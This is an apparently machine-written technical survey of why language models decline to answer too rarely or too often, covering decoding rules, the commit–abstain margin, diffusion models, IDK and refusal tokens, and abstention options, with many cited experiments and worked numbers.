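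Next-token prediction doesn't inherently make declining to answer less probable. "I don't know" consists of ordinary tokens, and a model can give them as much probability as any others. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state the general reason in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. For any distribution over responses, if the model's next-token probabilities equal that distribution's conditional probabilities, then sampling token by token reproduces the distribution exactly, by the chain rule.

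Suppose the ideal responder, asked who wrote an obscure novel, would say "I don't know" 60% of the time, "I can't tell" 30% of the time, and name an author 10% of the time. A left-to-right model matches this by giving "I" a probability of 0.90 as the first word, then "don't" a probability of 0.67 and "can't" 0.33. The probability of "I don't know" is then 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60, the same as the ideal responder's, so neither softmax nor the left-to-right order has made declining less likely.

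The ambiguity of a flat distribution matters less because the model does not have to decide from the distribution alone. The network computes that distribution from internal activations, which can contain information about why an answer is uncertain. If they do, training can teach the network to use this information to raise the probability of "I".

### Teacher forcing

The chain rule shows that a suitable next-token predictor exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan stress that "next-token prediction" refers to two procedures. In teacher forcing, which is used during training, the model predicts each token of a text after seeing the correct tokens before it. During generation, it sees its own earlier tokens instead. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) uses the common term "exposure bias" for this mismatch, which can cause one mistake to lead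 to more.

A popular criticism of autoregressive models is that their errors compound. If each token is wrong with probability ε, a response of L tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − ε)^L. With an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token response has only a 13% chance of containing no errors. The formula assumes that only one response is correct and that the model never recovers from an error. Even under those assumptions, the formula favours declining, since a four-token "I don't know" would contain no errors 96% of the time.

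Bachmann and Nagarajan worry more that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning the right first token at all. They demonstrated this with a simple puzzle in which several paths lead outwards from a central point and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. In training, the model sees the correct path so far, so it can find most later points by looking up the one connection that leads onwards. This shortcut doesn't help with the first step away from the centre, the only one that requires working out which path leads to the goal. Transformers and Mamba, a different architecture, both failed to learn the task, even on puzzles of the kind they had trained on.

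Something similar could happen with declining. Once a training example begins "Unfortunately, I don't", the model can predict the rest without using any information about whether it can answer the question, so it learns when to decline only from the first few tokens. This is speculative, because Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test abstention and the failure they describe arises in tasks where the first token depends on planning later ones. If the problem does affect declining, it lowers D, the total probability the model gives to declining, and the decoding rule is not the cause.

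### Taking back an answer

A stronger version of the criticism says that once a model has begun to answer, it can't withdraw those tokens. It can still add to them, as in "It was written by Jane Smith. Actually, I'm not sure that's right." Let p be the probability that the model declines at once, and r the probability that it abandons an answer it has started. The total probability of declining is

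p + (1 − p)r

When r is small, the opening almost entirely determines whether the model declines. With p = 0.30 and r = 0.05, for example, the total probability of declining is 0.335. To decline 90% of the time with the same p, a model would need an r of about 0.86.

A small r is not a decoding bias, however, because D counts every response that declines, including those that start with an answer. In this example, D is 0.335, which is the rate at which pure sampling declines. The bias appears when the decoding rule changes the choice of opening. If all the answers share one opening with a probability of 0.70, greedy decoding starts to answer. It then declines only if a withdrawal becomes the most probable continuation at some later point, which is unlikely when r is 0.05. R, the rate of declining under greedy decoding, is therefore probably zero, which would make R − D equal to −0.335. If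 r were high, greedy decoding would be more likely to decline after starting to answer.

### How often models withdraw an answer

Early chat models rarely reasoned before answering. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, and they gave their answer in the first token more than 95% of the time. The answer was often wrong, and the models went on to justify it with further false statements. The paper attributes this to the models staying consistent with the first token, even when they had the relevant knowledge. Asking them to think step by step improved accuracy, but 95% of the remaining wrong answers still came with the same kind of false justification.

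These results are more than three years old, and they concern wrong answers, not missed abstentions. Nguyen and colleagues found a mismatch between the first token and the full response in 2.4% of cases, which allows a rough estimate of r. The models' first token favoured answering on about 71% of the answerable questions and 27% of the unanswerable ones, or 49% overall, since half of the questions were answerable. Even if every mismatch was a withdrawn answer, r was only about 5% (2.4/49).

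r could be higher than average on the questions where withdrawing is appropriate. If every withdrawal happened on an unanswerable question, r on those questions was about 18% (4.8/27), and the models would have declined 78% of them instead of the 73% that the first token alone predicts. Nguyen and colleagues identified declining responses by matching patterns in the text, so they could have missed reversals in unusual wording. They also limited each response to 256 tokens, which would have cut off very late reversals.

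*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) also reports that models can retract their own wrong answers but seldom do. Retraction depends partly on what the paper calls the model's internal belief, a signal in its activations about whether the answer is correct. Changing this signal changed how often the model retracted its answers. A model that internally represents a wrong answer as correct is therefore less likely to retract it, however many tokens it has left.

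The blog post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* gives another reason that training may make withdrawal rare. In training, each new sentence of a text carries information from the outside world, so a model learns to treat earlier sentences as evidence. When it generates text, it treats sentences it made up as evidence too. Training a model to write like an expert makes this worse, because experts seldom stop in the middle of a text to say they were wrong. The post offers no measurements, and one commenter objected that OpenAI's o1 does backtrack in its reasoning when it reaches a fact it hasn't worked out.

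Other experiments confirm that models can change course after a mistake. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in partly written solutions and let models continue. Every model, including those without special training in reasoning, sometimes corrected the error. One wrote, "However, the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%." However, a planted error is not quite the same as one the model makes itself, and the behaviour of one reasoning model, QwQ, depended on the style of the text it had to continue.

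The length allowed for a reply also affects whether a model benefits from reconsidering its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had a user challenge models' answers to multiple-choice questions without giving a reason. With 1,024 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. With at most 96 tokens, the challenge left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. Because the user prompted these corrections, they provide little evidence of how often a model withdraws an answer unprompted.

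Some models can change their leading answer before they write anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that take a series of internal steps before giving an answer. In 32% of cases, one answer option led for at least three steps in a row before another overtook it and became the final answer. Just over half of these reversals ended at the correct option. Such a model can switch answers without contradicting text it has already written.

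In all three experiments, success meant replacing one answer with another. Models seem to switch from an answer to an abstention much less often, even when they reason at length. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* gave twelve reasoning models mathematics questions that had no answer, often because information was missing. The researchers also built a rule that counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the reasoning and stops the model when they become unusually dense. They set the threshold using only solvable problems.

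| Question set | Unanswerable: model abstained by itself | Unanswerable: rule stopped the model | Solvable: rule stopped the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 6.8% | 70.9% | 5.4% |
| UMWP | 9.0% | 48.7% | 5.5% |
| MiP | 1.1% | 73.4% | 3.2% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 0.5% | 75.3% | 2.6% |

These models had thousands of tokens in which to change course and often expressed doubt in their reasoning, yet they nearly always gave an answer. Being unable to delete tokens can't explain this, because a model can leave its reasoning in place and still end with "I can't determine this". Telling the models to answer only if confident raised abstention from 0.5% to 12.2% on the MMLU questions but lowered it from 6.8% to 5.4% on GSM-MC.

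The stopping rule also shows that a decoding procedure can strongly favour declining. A system that replied "I don't know" whenever the rule fired would decline at least 75% of the unanswerable MMLU questions, with no change to the model's weights. It would also wrongly decline about 3% of the solvable ones.

### The commit–abstain margin

Nguyen and colleagues turned their comparison of first-token scores into a single number, which they could read before the model had written anything. For a question x, the commit–abstain margin is

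Δ(x) = (highest score in C) − (highest score in A)

where A is their list of 17 tokens that open an abstention and C is every other token. A positive margin favours answering. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the margin also gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question, so its top answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as its top abstaining token.

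The ten models came from five families. The questions came from three benchmarks, with 1,000 from each. The unanswerable questions in KUQ concern matters that nobody can settle, such as future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require several facts, and the unanswerable ones are missing a document that contains one of those facts.

The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. When one question of each kind was picked at random, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, and between 64% and 91% depending on the model and benchmark. The network's next-token scores therefore do carry information about unanswerability, contrary to the strongest form of the softmax argument.

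A cutoff at zero still produced many errors, and averaging the models' published results shows that they differed by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Unanswerable, but margin favoured answering | Answerable, but margin favoured declining |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |
| Average | 27% | 29% |

On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B erred heavily towards declining. It favoured declining on 74% of the answerable questions and favoured answering on fewer than 2% of the unanswerable ones. This counts against the idea that writing from left to right simply favours answering, because errors should then lean towards answering on every benchmark.

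Early commitment can't have caused these errors, because the margin exists before the first token, when the model has no earlier words to stay consistent with. For the 27% of unanswerable questions that the models were ready to answer, training had already led them to assign the highest probability to an answer.

That doesn't fully rule out the decoding rule as a cause, though. Greedy decoding answers whenever the margin is above zero, even if the model was nearly as likely to decline. The published averages give a rough idea of how often sampling would abstain instead. On the unanswerable questions they were ready to answer, eight of the ten models had average margins between 1.5 and 3.6. If only the top two tokens mattered, pure sampling at those margins would begin with an abstention between 3% and 19% of the time. For the two Gemma models, with average margins of about 11 and 12, it would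 do so less than once in 50,000 attempts.

These figures are rough, because questions with margins near zero would raise the averages somewhat and other tokens also have some probability. They still suggest that greedy decoding suppresses only a minority of abstentions on these questions. The same eight models had average margins between −1.4 and −3.8 on answerable questions that they wrongly leaned towards declining. Pure sampling would therefore undo some mistakes in both directions, and its net effect on the rate of declining could be small.

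The first token is just as informative about other kinds of declining. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, trained a simple classifier on first-token probabilities to tell harmful requests from ordinary chat, greetings and thanks. Its F1 score for refusals, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was at least 0.987 for all seven models, including GPT-4o. Requests with something missing, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence, tended to produce first-token probabilities close to those for refusals. But these categories are much easier to tell apart than answerable and unanswerable questions. For the two reasoning models, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section before the response, so the results don't show whether reasoning would have changed it.

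### Early and late components

Nguyen and colleagues then asked which parts of the network produce the margin. A Transformer adds up the outputs of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP layers, which process each token separately. The margin is therefore approximately a constant plus a contribution from each head and MLP layer. Positive contributions favour answering and negative ones favour abstaining.

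To find the components that mattered, the researchers attached a gate to each promising candidate that could reduce the component's output towards zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. They labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. Together, the two groups made up 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, and the researchers named them the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

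Commitment-promoting components tended to come in earlier layers than abstention-promoting ones. The ratio of the first kind to the second averaged 1.8 to 1 in the first 80% of the layers, and the numbers evened out only near the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that support for answering builds up first and that a later correction is often too weak to reverse it. This sequence occurs across layers while the model computes a single token, which is a different process from a model committing itself by writing the first words of an answer.

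Changing the components' strength reduced one kind of error but increased the other. When the researchers tripled the outputs of the abstention-promoting components, the model wrongly favoured answering on 19.7% of the unanswerable test questions, down from 29.6%, but wrongly favoured abstaining on 41.5% of the answerable ones, up from 32.0%. Tripling the outputs of the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect. Even a thousandfold increase in the abstention-promoting outputs did not eliminate unsupported answers, while a tenfold increase in the commitment-promoting outputs nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions.

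Whether a component is labelled commitment-promoting or abstention-promoting depends on how its contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on whether it favours answering overall. In an example from the paper's appendix, a component contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones, and it counts as abstention-promoting although it favours answering in both cases. Removing the commitment-promoting components made models answer more often, although their label suggests the opposite. The circuit clearly affects the decision, but describing it as early support for answering followed by a late correction is a simplification.

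The best evidence that models fail to use information they have comes from a small neural network trained on the circuit's contributions. Its accuracy in deciding whether to answer was 81.4%, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of network trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit did about as well as the margin, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. On two benchmarks outside the network's training data, the average gain was 6.9 percentage points.

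A better cutoff for the margin probably wouldn't have fully matched the trained network, because the network also ranked questions better. It put a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the margin on the same test questions. Some information about unanswerability is therefore present in the components but lost when the model adds them into next-token scores. Decoding rules use only those scores, so changing the temperature or truncation can't recover it.

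### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models allow a partial test of whether left-to-right order matters, because they can fill in the end of a response before its beginning. They start with a fixed number of blank positions and predict a token for every blank at once. They keep the predictions with the highest confidence, then repeat until no blanks remain.

This freedom causes its own problem with the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. In *Rainbow Padding*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) asked LLaDA, a diffusion model, for a short program. It wrote the program when it had 128 positions available, but with 1,024 it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with EOS tokens. They call this EOS overflow.

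The cause is the padding in training examples. To process examples of different lengths together, developers fill the unused space after short responses with EOS tokens. This is harmless for an autoregressive model, because its training ignores the padding and no token can depend on later ones. A diffusion model, however, learns to predict the padding. In a long response space, nearly every training example has EOS in the last positions, so the model is most confident about those positions and fills them first. These EOS tokens then make EOS more probable in earlier positions.

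Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *VoidPadding*, used a simplified model to work out how far back EOS can spread. At the first stage, a blank position gets EOS if more than half of the training responses had ended by that point. The language model then behaves as if the response must belong to the shorter half, so EOS can spread back to the point where a quarter of all responses had ended. If the median training response had 200 tokens and a quarter had 80 or fewer, EOS would first fill the positions after about 200 and then spread back to about 80. Repeating the argument takes it back further.

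Their experiments on grade-school mathematics varied the decoding rule but kept the weights the same. LLaDA scored 76.8% when it had to finish each block of 64 positions before moving to the next, but 28.4% when it could fill all 512 positions in any order. Forbidding EOS raised the second score to 70.7%, although the model then often repeated itself. The order of filling therefore caused most of the drop in accuracy by exposing a fault that training had introduced.

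Kim and colleagues' remedy was to mark the end of a response with a single EOS and fill the remaining space with a repeating cycle of seven other tokens. This resembles the separate end tokens that Shi and colleagues used in translation. On harder mathematics problems, with 1,024 positions to fill, a LLaDA model trained with ordinary padding produced responses averaging 1.4 tokens and solved 0.9% of the problems. When trained with the new padding, it averaged 286 tokens and solved 34.3%.

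An empty response caused by EOS overflow depends on how much space the user allowed, not on what the model knows, so it is not an abstention. There are fewer measurements of actual abstention. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) compared two diffusion models with similar autoregressive models, all without instruction tuning. One test used questions about things that don't exist, and another used factual questions that had answers.

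| Model | Type | Declined when the subject didn't exist | Declined when the question had an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Autoregressive | 26.7% | 28.7% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 6.0% | 18.1% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 1.5% | 27.0% |

If left-to-right order were a major obstacle to declining, the diffusion models should have declined more often than their autoregressive counterparts. When asked about non-existent subjects, both diffusion models declined less often. On questions with answers, Dream declined more often and LLaDA less often. Comparing Dream with Qwen is more useful, because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights and LLaDA in practice fills its positions mostly from left to right. But the further training that turned Qwen into Dream could also have changed how often the model declines.

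Sampling the diffusion models repeatedly doesn't reveal many hidden abstentions either. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) examined three responses from each model to prompts that both LLaDA and Dream had answered falsely. LLaDA mostly repeated the same answer, and Dream mostly gave different ones. Repeated abstention was the main pattern on at most 2.2% of the prompts for either model. Choosing prompts that had produced false answers makes a low figure likely, so it doesn't estimate how often the models abstain in general.

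Instruction-tuned diffusion models may behave differently. Guo and Tan left them out of the main comparison because their refusal rates varied so much, and the tuned version of Dream declined far too often. The models they did compare can't revise a token after filling it in, so an early mistake can shape the rest of the response much as it does in an autoregressive model. The comparison therefore tests the order of writing but not whether revising tokens would help. Testing that would require diffusion models that can replace their own tokens, which developers have begun to build but Guo and Tan did not include.

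## Special tokens and answer options for declining

If models decline too rarely because "I don't know" can be worded in so many ways, training them to decline with a single token should help. In the earlier example, two openings that decline have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 and a name has 0.45, so greedy decoding picks the name. If a single token for declining had the combined probability of 0.55, greedy decoding would pick that token instead.

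Abstentions can open in many ways. Nguyen and colleagues listed 8 to 15 abstaining opening tokens for each of their ten models. Refusals are more uniform. According to *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), "I can't" accounts for about 88% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusals in a set of 11,000 prompts. A single token should therefore make more difference to abstention than to refusal.

Studies of such tokens often change several things at once. Adding the token changes how the probability of declining is divided, and new training can also change the size of that probability, D. A new threshold is the only one of these changes that is part of the decoding rule. It changes how much probability the system requires before it declines, which affects R but not D.

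### The IDK token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an "IDK" token to the vocabulary of existing models and continued their training on ordinary text. The method needs no labelled questions. Training normally pushes all the probability at each position towards the correct next token. Here, whenever the model's top prediction is wrong, part of the target moves to IDK:

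share moved to IDK = Π × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most probable token))

Π caps the share of the target probability that goes to IDK, and Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.5. Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and the correct answer, "France", 0.3. The share is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3/0.6) = 0.25, so the target becomes 75% "France" and 25% IDK. If the model gave "France" a probability of only 0.006, the share would be almost 0.5. When the top prediction is correct, the share is zero and a second term penalizes any probability on IDK.

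Because of the cap, no single training example favours IDK over the correct token. IDK can still become the most probable token, because it is the same in every example while the correct tokens differ. Suppose a model can't tell ten prompts apart, and each has a different correct continuation. The formula balances when IDK has a probability of about 0.43 and each of the ten continuations has about 0.06, so greedy decoding picks IDK. Probability is now split among the answers, which is the reverse of the problem the token was meant to solve.

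Cohen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on factual questions reworded as sentences to complete. They measured precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, and recall, the share of all questions answered correctly.

| Method | New weights? | TriviaQA precision / recall | PopQA precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 52.0 / 52.0 | 35.5 / 35.5 |
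| Threshold on first-token probability | No | 70.4 / 41.1 | 64.6 / 20.6 |
| Agreement among several samples | No | 68.5 / 52.5 | 68.7 / 20.4 |
| IDK token | Yes | 72.5 / 52.0 | 78.1 / 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, the token removed more than half of the wrong answers without reducing the number of correct ones. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts, the model attempted only about 26% of the questions (20.5% recall divided by 78.1% precision). Its wrong answers fell from 64.5% of all questions to about 6%, but it also lost 42% of its correct answers. Cohen and colleagues describe the loss of recall as small, which is fair for TriviaQA but not for PopQA.

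The methods in the two middle rows use the original weights and achieve most of the gain in precision. The agreement method answers only if more than half of the samples have similar meanings. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within 1.7 points of the IDK token's on all five sets of questions. Much of the information needed to abstain was therefore already in the original model's probabilities, and a different decoding rule could use it. The token's practical advantage is that it needs only one response instead of several.

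Ordinary training on the same text left the scores almost unchanged, so the extra text didn't cause the improvement. The new objective added a word to the vocabulary and also changed the model's internal activations. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that after IDK training, these activations predicted more accurately whether the model's answer would be correct.

When trained on this objective without the cap and the penalty, models learned to put most of their probability on IDK everywhere. Even with both, training failed for the two smallest models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters.

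The token also did not replace all other ways of declining. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of the trained Mistral model's responses that lacked the correct answer, and in 16% of them the model abstained with words such as "unknown" or "mystery".

A token that can appear at any position is also a problem in long texts. If IDK has a probability of 1% at each step, a sampled text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing it. When Cohen and colleagues tested summarization, they made the decoder ignore the token.

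### Refusal tokens and the threshold

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3 8B on responses that began with either a "refuse" token or a "respond" token. These tokens appear only at the start of a response. "Refuse" covers declining in general, and the examples included questions with no determinate answer, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests for its personal feelings and unsafe requests.

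After training, the system can use a simple rule:

generate the refuse token if its probability is greater than T

For example, when asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", the model answers with a low T that H.G. Wells wrote the book, but with a high T it answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

To apply the fixed-weights test to the threshold, suppose the refuse token has probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.90 on four questions, and that this token settles whether the model declines. D averages 0.40. Greedy decoding amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so it declines only the last question, and R − D is −0.15. A threshold of 0.1 declines three of the four, and R − D is +0.35. The four probabilities come from training and are the same in both cases, so the usual threshold of 0.5 is a decoding choice.

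Jain and colleagues' results roughly separate the three changes. Their test had 1,000 queries that called for declining and 379 that looked similar but were fine to answer. The F1 scores measure how well the models identified the queries to decline.

| Training | Rule | F1 | Indeterminate questions declined | Acceptable queries declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat data | Sampling | 0.644 | 38.7% | 1.3% |
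| Plus examples of when to decline | Sampling | 0.918 | 80.4% | 18.2% |
| Same examples, one refuse token | Sampling | 0.940 | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| Same examples, one refuse token | T = 0.1 | 0.938 | 88.5% | 22.8% |
| Same examples, one token per category | Sampling | 0.935 | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Same examples, one token per category | T = 0.1 for two categories | 0.946 | 93.6% | 11.9% |

The new examples account for nearly all the improvement. They raised F1 by 0.274, while the single token added 0.022. Lowering the threshold for that token made the model decline more often, both rightly and wrongly, and left F1 about the same. With separate tokens, lowering the threshold for just two categories added 0.011 to F1. That gain may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same queries they used to measure it.

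The threshold is still useful because it lets an operator balance wrong answers against unnecessary abstentions without retraining the model. A medical service might accept more unnecessary abstentions than a trivia game would. But changing the threshold doesn't improve the trade-off itself, which is fixed by the model's training.

The token also doesn't completely control the response. After the refuse token, the model declined in 1,019 cases and answered in 29. After the respond token, it answered in 277 cases and declined in 46, or 14% of the time. In a separate experiment on questions about recent events, the model still declined about 35% of answerable queries even at the highest thresholds. Jain and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to decline that the model had learned from ordinary chat data.

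The token did make the decision more stable. Over five samples per query, the model with the token either always declined or always answered on 87% of queries, compared with 81% for the model without it.

A threshold doesn't require a new token. Kainan and Zychlinski describe a method that adds up the probabilities of ordinary openings such as "I'm sorry" at the first position. An operator could apply a cut-off to that total, although someone has to list the openings first.

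### Later token methods

Newer work focuses on where to put the token in the response and how to choose which training examples get it. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) puts an IDK token after the answer. The researchers sampled five responses from Llama 3.2-3B to each training question. If all five were wrong, they added the token to the correct answer and gave those questions less weight in training.

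The trained model might therefore reply "Glasgow, Scotland" and then add the token. Whether this counts as declining depends on whether the system then hides the answer, shows it with a warning, or blocks the token.

Adding the token at the end worked better than putting it first or replacing the whole answer with it. When the token comes last, the model can base it on the finished answer instead of choosing it before writing anything.

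The researchers also gave the same token to R-Tuning, an older method that classifies each training example as either within or outside the model's knowledge. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of training.

| Correct answers wrongly marked IDK | R-Tuning | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 50.2% | 11.4% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 75.3% | 21.6% |
| SciQ (science) | 44.4% | 3.7% |

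The same token can thus be a fairly good warning or a nearly useless one. Training with it also lowered average accuracy to 37.0%, compared with 39.2% when the researchers kept the weighting of examples but left out the token.

Another method, Selective Abstention Learning (SEAL), combines three changes. *PRISM* (2026) describes SEAL as adding a rejection token, training the model to use it when the target doesn't match what the model knows, and penalizing continuations during decoding if the token is probable. Comparing SEAL with an ordinary model therefore can't show which change helped. In its own comparison, *PRISM* kept the penalty but left out beam search so that a stronger search wouldn't confound the result.

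Training can also build in a threshold. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning. The rewards were:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

If the model has a probability c of being correct, its average reward is 7c − 2 without the marker and 3.5c with it, so using the marker gives a higher average reward when c is below about 0.57. Changing the rewards would move this cut-off but would require retraining the model, whereas an operator can change Jain and colleagues' T at any time.

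On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain probably comes from formatting, because the share of responses with a proper final answer line went from 59% to almost 100%. The marker signals that the surrounding system may need to look something up, but it doesn't make the model decline.

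In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to state a confidence p after its answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being correct is c, its average reward is 2cp − p², which is highest when p equals c. The share of its wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% before training to 3.9% after. The operator can choose the confidence cut-off for declining after training.

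*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) had already trained models to produce one token when their answer was probably right and another when it was probably wrong. All of these methods require access to the weights, so people who use a model through a company's interface can't apply them.

### Adding "Unknown" to the options

Users can give a model a short way to decline, without any training, by adding one to a list of answer options. Ling and colleagues found that this can make models abstain far too often. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions whose answer was either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time.

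The wording of the option for declining had little effect. Ling and colleagues found that replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the option to a different position in the list also made little difference.

Many of these abstentions were mistaken, but perhaps fewer than the drop in accuracy suggests. When the researchers removed the option to abstain and asked the same questions, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If the models either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about 32% of these answers (2 × 0.66 − 1). Ling and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since a model can also be systematically wrong.

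Out of every 100 questions, the models abstained on about 34 and would have answered about 23 of those correctly. By the same formula, 11 of the 23 correct answers would have come from knowledge and the other 12 from guessing. About half of the lost accuracy may therefore have been lucky guesses, which are no great loss to a user who wants reliable answers.

The option also carried real information. On questions for which "Unknown" was the right answer, the models chose it 85.1% of the time.

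Greedy decoding doesn't seem to be the main cause of wrong abstentions. Ling and colleagues took the questions on which models had wrongly abstained and asked each one three times at the default temperature. The models chose "Unknown" all three times on 66.1% of them, so the average probability of abstaining on these questions must have been at least 66%. On most of them, the model already strongly favoured "Unknown" when the prompt offered it, so greedy decoding wasn't turning a slight preference into an abstention.

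Much of that preference comes from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the two smallest of four Gemma models, the tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the untuned ones. On one of the two sets of logic questions, mistaken abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points for each point of accuracy gained from tuning. In the two largest models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, tuning still improved accuracy but hardly increased abstention.

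Ling and colleagues suggest that the training examples cause the problem. A model gets the same reward for abstaining because a question has no answer as for abstaining because the question is hard, so it may learn to abstain whenever the reasoning gets difficult. Abstention increased with the number of reasoning steps, though it could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps.

Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four ordinary options lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any set. Relabelling the true-or-false options as A, B and C didn't reduce abstention much, so the letters don't explain the difference between the two formats. The subject matter might explain it, since both sets of logic questions come from collections in which "Unknown" is a standard third label, while most of the multiple-choice questions were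 about science, medicine and other school subjects. The experiments don't show whether the number of options or the kind of problem matters more.

*Second Guess* (2026) uses this sensitivity by giving the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" added at a random position. The system abstains if the model's answer changes at all, even if the model switches to another ordinary option rather than "I don't know".

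### The confidence at which models abstain

Models can abstain on multiple-choice questions much more often than Ling and colleagues found. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o on 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, although every question had a correct answer.

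The instructions probably explain much of the difference, because they included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and the line "It's better to be safe than sorry." The models and questions also differed from those of Ling and colleagues, but GPT-5.4-nano abstained on only 5.6% of a multiple-choice set on which its accuracy was 50.6%. The prompt can make a short option for declining likely or unlikely, so offering one doesn't guarantee a particular rate of abstention.

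The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o's confidence in its original answer predicted its abstentions. They fitted a curve of this form:

probability of abstaining = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and difficulty is based on how often GPT-4o got the question right when the options were in different orders. The predicted chance of abstaining is 50% at a confidence of about 77%, so GPT-4o behaved roughly as if it needed to be 77% sure before answering. That chance fell gradually, by about 12 points for a 10-point rise in confidence. Confidence predicted abstention far better than difficulty did, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

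This 77% is a corrected confidence, so it can't be used directly as a decoder's threshold. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were much too extreme, so the researchers first flattened them with a temperature of 4.1. If the other three options are equally likely, a corrected confidence of 77% corresponds to a raw probability of about 99.98%. A threshold of 0.77 on the raw probabilities would therefore accept many answers on which GPT-4o tends to abstain.

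The 77% also reflects learned behaviour under a particular prompt. GPT-4o used greedy decoding throughout, so it abstained whenever the number of the fifth option was the most probable token. Three other models given the same option abstained between 27% and 82% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did so on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

Experiments on Gemma 3 27B show that confidence causally affects abstention. Adding the difference in internal activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers cut abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

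A prompt can also state how confident a model must be to answer, but models follow this threshold only loosely. Told to answer only if it was more than 46% sure, GPT-4o still abstained half the time when it was 80% confident. Gemma hardly reacted to the same prompt, abstaining less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. Of 20 rewordings, 13 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a stated threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one with the highest abstention rate.

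### Decoders built to abstain

Some decoding rules encourage abstention without changing the weights or adding a token. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, run the model on three prompts at each step. One has only the question, another adds a passage that may contain the answer, and another also tells the model to abstain if it doesn't know. The decoder mixes the resulting token scores:

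mixed score = w₁ × (question only) + w₂ × (with passage) + (1 − w₁ − w₂) × (with abstention instruction)

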